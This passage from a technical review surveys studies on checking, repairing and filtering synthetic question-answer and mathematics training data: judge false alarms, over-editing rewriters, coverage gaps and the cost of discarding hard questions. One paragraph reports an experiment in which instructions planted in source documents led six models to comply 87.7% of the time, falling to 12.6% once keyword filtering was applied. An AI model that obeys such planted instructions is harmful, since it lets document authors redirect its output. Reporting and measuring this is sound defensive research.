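False alarms are also more common on some kinds of answer than others. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested GPT, Grok and Gemini models as judges of answers based on supplied text. The judges had to flag answers that had adopted a planted false claim. Precision ranged from 78% to 94% and recall from 78% to 91%, depending on which models generated and judged the answers. Of 209 apparent false alarms, 176 were on answers that noted conflicting evidence, called the evidence insufficient, or declined to answer. If a developer discarded everything these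 judges flagged, the training data would contain fewer examples of such answers.

Recall also depends on how subtle the errors are. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can detect wrong legal citations. The models caught nearly all citations of the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic as the claim. A model checking answers against a product manual could similarly accept a section that discusses the right feature but does not support the answer.

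### Errors in synthetic mathematics

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) built *MathClean*, a benchmark for cleaning synthetic question-answer data. They used language models to rewrite school and competition problems and then answer them. Graduate students in science and engineering marked the results. The answer set contains 2,000 answers to sound questions, and 610 of these answers are wrong.

On the easier 800 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts were right 80.75% of the time. This is barely better than accepting every answer, which would be right 79.6% of the time because 637 of the 800 are correct. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, scored lower than GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues conclude that strong models perform poorly at this task.

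The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) are enough to calculate how many wrong answers each model caught and how many correct ones it flagged. These counts are a better guide to filtering than the scores themselves.

| Checker | Wrong answers caught, easier set | Correct answers flagged, easier set | Wrong answers caught, harder set | Correct answers flagged, harder set |
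|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 8% | 49% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 11% | 59% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 19% | 72% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 63% | 21% | 76% | 22% |

Discarding the answers that o1-preview flagged would have reduced the error rate in the easier set from 20.4% to 10.9%, although its accuracy was only 75.4%. GPT-4o was more accurate, but after discarding the answers it flagged, 12.8% of the remaining answers would still have been wrong.

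The benchmark also tests whether models detect flawed questions, such as one that divides 64 students into groups of 32.5. Half of its 4,000 questions are flawed, and no model correctly judged more than 77% of either the easier or the harder questions. In one case, o1 accepted a geometry problem that gave an angle incompatible with the side lengths. Rewriting the answer cannot fix a question that contradicts itself, so the developer has to correct the question or discard the pair.

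All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and models have become far better at mathematics since. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.90 against expert labels at detecting solutions with unsound reasoning. That test used different data and a different kind of error, so its score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

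### How the prompt changes the verdict

Developers partly set r and f when they write the checker's instructions. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tried several prompts while looking for a factuality judge to use in training. They took 200 passages from a filtered collection of mostly web text and split each in two. The judge read the first part and labelled the original continuation, usually written by a person, as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one.

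The table shows the share of original continuations that each judge labelled as definite hallucinations. In these tests, the judges had no reference text to compare the continuations with.

| Instructions to the judge | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for hallucinations, inconsistencies and anything implausible given the earlier text | 39.5% | 53.0% | 10.8% |
| Judge factual accuracy only, using general knowledge | 7.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
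| Also tolerate plausible invented details | 1.5% | 33.0% | 0.5% |
| Also ignore style and odd turns in the narrative | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o flagged 79 of the 200 continuations with the first prompt and 3 with the third. With the same third prompt, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged 66.

Nobody checked the facts in the original continuations, so their true error rate is unknown, but it can't have changed between prompts. An estimate of a dataset's error rate from a single model and a single prompt, such as those in the first section, could therefore be several times too high or too low.

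More lenient prompt wording also lets more bad text through. When GPT-4o judged continuations written by the model in training, the share it labelled as definite hallucinations fell from 90.5% with the first prompt to 43.4% with the fourth. Some of this drop comes from fewer false alarms and some from missed errors, but the proportions are unknown without correct labels.

A developer can choose between prompts by running each one on the same few hundred hand-labelled answers and comparing r and f. Agreement with another model is a poor substitute for hand labels, because that model's verdicts also depend on its prompt.

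### Corrections to text that was already right

The rewriting step has its own error rates, s and d. Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) trained a model to fix factual errors in news summaries (*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*). A fifth of its training examples were correct summaries that it had to leave unchanged. Even so, they report that it often rewrote correct summaries and could introduce new errors.

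They tested it on every summary and, separately, on only those flagged by FactCC, an automatic factuality classifier. The table shows the share of summaries that FactCC judged factual, followed by the share that a second classifier, Ent-DAE, judged factual. The three summarisers are an early neural model, the stronger BART, and a pointer-generator network, which copies heavily from the article.

| Summariser | Classifier | Original | All processed | Only flagged ones processed |
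|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural model | FactCC | 19.4% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| Early neural model | Ent-DAE | 29.7% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| BART | FactCC | 46.3% | 42.3% | 53.1% |
| BART | Ent-DAE | 72.6% | 78.9% | 81.7% |
| Pointer-generator | FactCC | 80.6% | 75.4% | 78.3% |
| Pointer-generator | Ent-DAE | 93.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

Correction helped the least accurate summaries and harmed the most accurate ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Correcting only the flagged summaries gave better results in every row, although FactCC's scores are weak evidence for this because FactCC was also used to choose which summaries to correct.

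The pointer-generator results also put a lower limit on how many factual summaries the corrector spoiled. When it processed every summary, the share that FactCC classified as factual fell by 5.1 points, so it must have spoiled at least 6% of the factual summaries, even if it fixed no errors. Ent-DAE's figures imply at least 3%. The cleaner in the illustration spoils 4.5% of the correct answers (f × d), so the illustration's invented numbers are not extreme. However, the corrector was a small model by current standards, and automatic classifiers make mistakes.

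Recent models still edit text that needs no editing. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5) on proofreading paragraphs of professional Chinese writing. Some paragraphs contained planted errors of fact or language, and others had no errors. With a prompt alone, the models made 0.33 to 0.46 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, or about two per average paragraph. When the models corrected language first and then used web search to correct facts, the rate rose to between 0.52 and 1.15.

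The models' stated reason for these edits was often that the new wording was "more formal" or "more standard". Such changes may leave the facts intact, so a high rate of unnecessary edits does not imply an equally high rate of new errors. But each unnecessary rewrite could still change a number or drop a condition.

A model told to leave good text alone may still change it. Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite unsafe passages and copy safe ones exactly. At first, it reproduced only about a tenth of the safe passages word for word. After they trained it with a reward for exact copying, its versions of safe passages shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals.

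Developers who cannot train the rewriter can still limit unnecessary edits. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that most versions share. This improved grammar correction with various prompts. It should also remove factual changes that appear in only one version, but not those that the model repeats in most versions.

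Kai and colleagues had models list the problems in a text before changing anything. Compared with finding and correcting errors in a single pass, this reduced edits to error-free text by 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only about 9% for Qwen3-235B.

### Why completing an answer can add errors

Some cleaning prompts, including those in the television-manual experiment, count an incomplete answer as faulty, so the rewriter adds material to answers that contain nothing false.

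Each claim a rewriter adds can be wrong. If each claim independently has probability p of being wrong, an answer with n claims is entirely correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3%, an answer with four claims has an 89% chance of being entirely correct. If the rewriter adds three more claims with the same error rate, that chance falls to 81%. The average FactScore would not show this drop, because it would stay at 97%.

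Adding three such claims to a correct answer makes d in the earlier formula about 9%, even if the rewriter leaves the original sentences unchanged. The value should be lower when the rewriter copies a missing step from a manual, and higher when it writes the step from memory.

Models also add material when told not to. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), four language models were prompted to rewrite citizens' contributions to a public consultation in clearer language without adding anything. The researchers examined 100 rewrites that human annotators had to correct. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that was not in the original.

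The simplest precaution is to handle completeness separately from truth. A developer can have the checker flag only false or unsupported claims, then decide whether short answers are a problem. If they are, the developer can limit the rewriter to adding sentences it can support with a quote from the source.

### When to discard and when to repair

Repair works best when the checker has a source that contains the right answer. In the study by Kai and colleagues, the four models, given only a prompt, corrected factual errors with an average precision of 24% and recall of 31%. A single pass with web search raised the average F1 score from 27% to 50%. The prompt-only averages may be too high, because DeepSeek-V3.2's figures are identical to its results on another part of the test, which may be a copying mistake. But the scoring accepted only one correction per error, so it marked some valid alternatives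 as wrong.

For repair to work, the flags must also be precise and the errors local. The fine-tuned checker in Krishna and colleagues' study had access to the source document and flagged errors with 95% precision, and annotators accepted 78% of its suggested replacements. This acceptance rate is the most direct evidence for s, although it ranged from 40% to 100% depending on which model had written the summary. Mishra and colleagues used an editor that retrieves documents before it changes anything, and they report that editing raised factuality scores by 3.3 to 9.3 points for three models. Some of that gain probably came from deleting false statements rather than correcting them.

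An obvious error can also make the model miss a deeper one. In one of the Chinese medical texts, a misspelled diagnosis was also the wrong diagnosis for the symptoms. Models often corrected the spelling but left the medical error. The rewritten sentence looks better than the original, so a later reviewer may be less likely to question it.

Discarding a flagged example is safer than rewriting it when there is no source to consult, when the question itself is faulty, or when the answer depends on something invented. Discarding also works well when a developer can easily generate more data, because a checker's false alarms then waste computation but add no new errors.

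However, discarding can remove most of a poor dataset. More than 80% of the summaries in one of Balachandran and colleagues' news datasets were not factual, so a good filter would have left very little. The researchers instead rewrote nearly all of them, which raised the factuality scores of all four older summarisers they tested on that dataset, in one case from 22% to 50%. Discarding is also harmful when the flagged items are unusual or difficult, or are the only examples of their kind.

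A developer can combine the two methods by rewriting flagged answers, checking the new versions and discarding any that fail. In the original illustration, 185 answers are rewritten, and about 60 of the new versions are wrong. If the second check has the same r and f as the first, about 30 of those wrong answers pass. The final dataset keeps 95% of the answers, with an error rate of 8.4%, while discarding alone keeps 81.5%, with an error rate of 6.1%. This assumes the second check catches errors in the rewrites as easily as in the originals, which is less likely if one model does both the rewriting and the checking.

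## What a check for correctness leaves out

Even if cleaning removed every wrong answer, the remaining data could still train a poor model. A checker judges one pair at a time, so it cannot detect that the dataset has no questions about half of the manual, or no examples that teach the model to decline a question. Filtering also removes a larger share of the hard questions, because generators make most of their mistakes on them.

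### Questions the generator never asks

A generator given the television manual's page on saving energy might write three questions about Motion Lighting and none about Auto Power Off. All three answers could be right, but a model trained on them would learn nothing about when the television turns itself off.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly generators cover a text. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B wrote questions and other requests about random stretches of three collections. Five kinds of prompt asked for factual questions, summaries, restructured information, practical uses or creative discussion. Qwen3-32B then marked the shortest passages that each request depended on. Coverage is the share of the text that at least one request depended on.

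| Source text | Requests written | Text covered | Unsupported requests, Qwen3-4B | Unsupported requests, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One research paper | 4,000 | 93.0–94.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Clinical documents on ten patients | 65,000 | 75.5–86.4% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| 16 research papers | 65,000 | 78.4–81.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Coverage rose quickly and then levelled off. The clinical documents contain about 114,000 tokens, so the generators wrote more than one request for every two tokens and still left at least 14% of the text unused. Even with a single kind of prompt, they tended to use a passage many times or not at all. Some of the unused text was presumably headings and references that nobody needs to ask about, so the amount of unused text overstates the number of missing facts.

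Different prompts often drew on the same passages. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the amount of text both prompts used divided by the amount either used. It averaged 0.55–0.68 for the single paper and 0.39–0.46 for the two longer collections. Some overlap is unavoidable, since two prompts that each used a random 70% of a text would score about 0.54, so the repeated use of the same passages is better evidence of uneven coverage than the overlap figures are.

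Layout partly determined which passages the generators chose. When the researchers put a banner reading "most important passage in this excerpt" above an inconspicuous paragraph, the share of questions that drew on it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. Leftover web code had a much larger effect. When they planted copies of a meaningless fragment of code throughout each collection, between 52.6% and 85.3% of the questions were about the fragment, on average across six generators. A checker could approve the answers to these questions because the fragment supports them.

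Checking can remove the unsupported requests in the table, but it cannot add questions that the generator never wrote. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), which generates practice problems to train reasoning models, generating more candidates before filtering produced more problems of suitable difficulty but did not make up for their lack of novelty.

Choosing the subject of each question in advance works better. When Alimaskina and colleagues assigned every question a target sentence, the share of questions about the planted fragment fell from 85.3% to 52.9% for the single paper, from 52.6% to 17.4% for the clinical documents and from 61.8% to 17.5% for the 16 papers. Asking for four different questions at once helped less. The researchers did not measure whether target sentences increased coverage or improved the trained model. They also warn that such questions may miss relations between sentences,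 such as how one television setting affects another.

*AFCS* (2026) describes a similar method. The generator receives one fact at a time and writes ten question-answer pairs about it. A language model then estimates what share of the source's facts appear in the generated data. Developers could also check an existing dataset for missing facts by linking each question to the source sentence that supports it and listing the sentences that no question uses.

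### How much coverage matters

Missing questions do less harm when the trained model can consult the manual when answering, because it can look up Auto Power Off even if no training question mentioned it. To answer without the manual, the model must have already learned the fact, though not necessarily from a question. *DKL* (2026) trained a model on the full text of a book plus questions about chapters 1 to 3, and its performance also improved on chapters 4 and 5. The questions may have helped the model retrieve facts it had learned from the text.

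High coverage also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compared question-answer pairs with other kinds of text that a model had generated from the same sources. The pairs contained the answers to the largest share of 100 test questions, yet a model trained on them was weaker than one trained on the more varied texts. The researchers found that the pairs for any one source were highly repetitive.

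The television-manual experiment is a reason not to pursue variety for its own sake. The crowdsourced questions had more varied wording, with about 54 distinct three-word sequences per 100 words, compared with about 40 in the generated questions. Still, models trained on the generated pairs had slightly higher FactScores. Lewis and colleagues had spread those pairs evenly across sections of the manual, so the questions covered many topics despite their less varied wording.

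### Examples of declining to answer

A customer-support model will sometimes receive the wrong page of a manual, or a question that the manual does not answer. Lewis and colleagues found that the manual could answer only 26% of the 100 forum questions in a development set. Training a model only on passages that contain the answer gives it no examples of unanswerable questions, however carefully the data is cleaned.

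The researchers therefore made 100 more examples, none written by people. They copied random questions from the training pairs Llama-3 had generated, replaced each passage with a random one from elsewhere in the manual, and had Llama-3 answer again. In one example, a question about selecting Dynamic mode came with a passage about picture distortion. Llama-3 replied that it could not find any information about selecting Dynamic mode in that section. Because the reply names the feature, a customer can see that the system understood the question.

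The table shows the human ratings with and without these examples.

| Model | Good answers, manual questions (of 50) | Good answers, forum questions (of 50) | Total (of 100) | Hallucinations | "Other" errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no fine-tuning | 42 | 33 | 75 | 13 | 5 |
| Trained on 416 generated pairs | 46 | 36 | 82 | 7 | 7 |
| Trained on the same pairs plus 100 examples | 47 | 44 | 91 | 6 | 2 |

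FactScore on the manual questions also rose, from 0.9211 to 0.9461, but a gain of that size on 50 questions could be due to chance. The human ratings are stronger evidence. The difference between 91 and 75 good answers was statistically significant (p = 0.0026). The comparison that isolates the effect of the added examples, 91 against 82, fell just short of significance on the same test (p is about 0.06).

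Eight of the nine additional good answers were to forum questions. Hallucinations fell by only one, while "other" errors, such as a misleading "No" at the start of a refusal, fell from seven to two. The added examples therefore seem to have taught the model mainly to decline clearly. Its answers to forum questions also became 39% shorter, and the raters found no case where it declined a question that the passage answered.

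By comparison, the models trained on manually cleaned data and on GPT-4o-cleaned data differed by one good answer in 100. That comparison used crowdsourced questions, however, while the researchers added the 100 examples to generated ones. Nobody tested the same examples with the crowdsourced questions, or added 100 ordinary pairs to see how much of the gain came from extra training. Still, the examples took little work to make, and they probably improved the model more than the choice between those two cleaners did.

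Cleaning could also undo this improvement. Lewis and colleagues' checking prompt lists "answer not available" among the faults, so a checker could flag a correct refusal and have it rewritten as an answer. Cleaning can also add too many refusals. Claim filtering, for example, left some models declining questions they could have answered. Random passages are easy to recognise as irrelevant. When a real search fails, it is more likely to return a page about a related feature, so passages from neighbouring sections might be better training examples.

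### Correct answers with unwanted text

A solution can reach the right answer and still contain text that a model should not learn. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), one problem was to find what fraction of a wall somebody could paint in 9 minutes if the whole wall took 45. A generated solution reached the correct answer, 1/5, and then went on to an unrelated discussion of spelling. A checker that compared only the final answer would accept this solution, but fine-tuning would use the whole text.

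Instructions hidden in a source document can have a similar effect. Alimaskina and colleagues planted instructions in documents and had six models answer questions about the surrounding text. One instruction was to write a fixed phrase and then answer normally, and the models did so in nearly every answer. A checker looking only for false claims might pass such answers. Across 17 kinds of instruction, the models complied 87.7% of the time on average. Removing sentences that matched a list of keywords and patterns before the models read the text reduced this to 12.6%.

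### Why filters keep the easy questions

Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions are easy and 300 are hard, and the generator answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. A perfect checker keeps 630 easy pairs and 120 hard ones, so the share of hard questions falls from 30% to 16%.

A developer without a perfect checker might have the generator answer each question three times and keep only those where all three answers agree. If wrong answers never agree, this keeps about 510 easy questions (700 × 0.9³) but about 19 hard ones (300 × 0.4³). Hard questions then make up less than 4% of the data.

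In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a mathematics problem is solvable. It rejected 30% of genuine problems from the MATH benchmark, including half of those at the highest difficulty level. *RARE* (2026) reports that language models wrongly rejected many questions when filtering them for a document-search benchmark. People reviewed 120 rejected items from each of two filters and judged 51 from one and 59 from the other to be sound. The researchers accepted this loss because a flawed question does more harm in a benchmark than a missing one.

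Filtering factual data may remove rare facts or specific details. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, for example, tended to keep vaguer claims. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on facts that only a handful of web pages contain. Its researchers looked for these facts in pages that a standard quality filter for training text would discard. They did not measure how many rare facts the filter removes altogether, but a developer who wants a model to know obscure facts should check whether a general quality filter removes them.

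### What the lost questions cost

Seegmiller and colleagues also measured how filtering affects the trained model. They had one model write 150,000 mathematics problems and another solve each one three times, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on differently filtered versions of this data. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average score on two benchmarks, first after training on everything each method kept and then after training on 45,000 problems from each version.

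| Method | Problems kept | Score, all kept problems | Score, 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a problem if all three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Keep a problem if a model calls it solvable | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Keep a problem if at least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep every problem with its first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep every problem, using the majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

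The strictest filter produced the worst model when the researchers used all the data it kept. With equal numbers of problems, the methods performed about equally well. The filter therefore hurt mainly by removing data, and its more reliable solutions brought no clear benefit. A developer could generate more problems, but at this rate would need about 500,000 to end up with 150,000. The last row suggests that a less wasteful approach is to use the repeated solutions to choose the best available answer to each question, and to keep all the questions.

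*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) found that heavy filtering lowered accuracy most on the hardest questions. The researchers trained models to turn questions into database queries, using real and generated data. With a two-stage filter that dropped 20.4% of the generated data, the models reached 65.7% accuracy overall and 42.8% on the hardest queries. With the first stage alone, which dropped 80%, they reached 60.7% and 33.7%.

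### Experiments in which filtering answers did not help

The largest set of tests comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, who ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for training reasoning models. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied various filters, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the remaining answers.

Training on all the answers gave an average score of 41.9 over eight mathematics, programming and science benchmarks, compared with 41.6 for a random half and 40.0 for answers that a GPT model had verified. The random half separates the effect of the filter from that of having less data. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, training on verified answers gave a score of 61.4, and training on the random half gave 64.8. No filter clearly beat using all the answers in any of the three subjects, so the researchers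 did not filter the answers in their final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

Choosing the questions helped more than checking the answers. The best method for programming kept the questions that a language model rated most difficult, and the best method for mathematics and science kept those with the longest model-written responses. The best methods beat random selection by about 4 to 6 points in mathematics and programming. In *SPARQ* (2025), however, selecting for difficulty helped very slightly with a small mathematics dataset and hurt with a larger one.

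Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, found that wrong answers could be worth keeping. They trained a model on either 1,000 of its own solutions to mathematics problems or only the 421 that reached the correct answer. The model scored higher on two competition tests when trained on the full set, with 50.0% against 43.3% on one and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. But each test has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems and six, and the full set was also more than twice as large. Both kinds of training lowered the model's score on the first test, which had been 73.3%.

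*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can train a better reasoner than correct solutions written by people. Such solutions can still contain many correct steps, which probably explains part of the result. But if a short factual answer is wrong, such as the year a bridge opened, the training pair contains little else for a model to learn. Experiments on reasoning data therefore do not show that developers can safely leave errors in factual question-answer data.

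### Experiments in which filtering helped

Filtering helped in *CLI-Universe* (2026), which trained a model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The model scored 33.4 when trained on only the 6,000 attempts that passed every test, compared with 28.2 when trained on all 10,000. These tests checked the result of each attempt, which is usually more reliable than asking a language model to judge it.

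The size of the trained model may also matter. When Guha and colleagues compared verified and unverified versions of an earlier dataset, verification lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. A developer who tests a filter on a small model to save money could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a large one.

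Results can also depend on how a developer measures success. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), removing incorrect programs from the training data improved the model's first attempts on all three programming benchmarks, but had little effect on the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. Users of a question-answering system normally see only one answer, so the improvement in first attempts would matter more to them.

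Some data is too poor to use without a filter. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), models attempted research-level mathematics problems, and two model judges marked about 4% of the attempts as correct. In 25 of the 100 attempts that the researchers read, the model had not tried to solve the problem. Fine-tuning a small model on the unfiltered attempts caused it to produce garbled output and hallucinations.

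A filter for obvious failures does not have to remove every wrong answer. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a method that gives a model hints when it gets stuck on a mathematics problem. Keeping only the solutions it reached without help would have left no examples of the problems it could not solve alone. The researchers instead removed examples in which the generation process had failed. This kept examples of those problems and increased the trained model's gain over training on unaided attempts from 1.0 to 3.9 points on a competition test.
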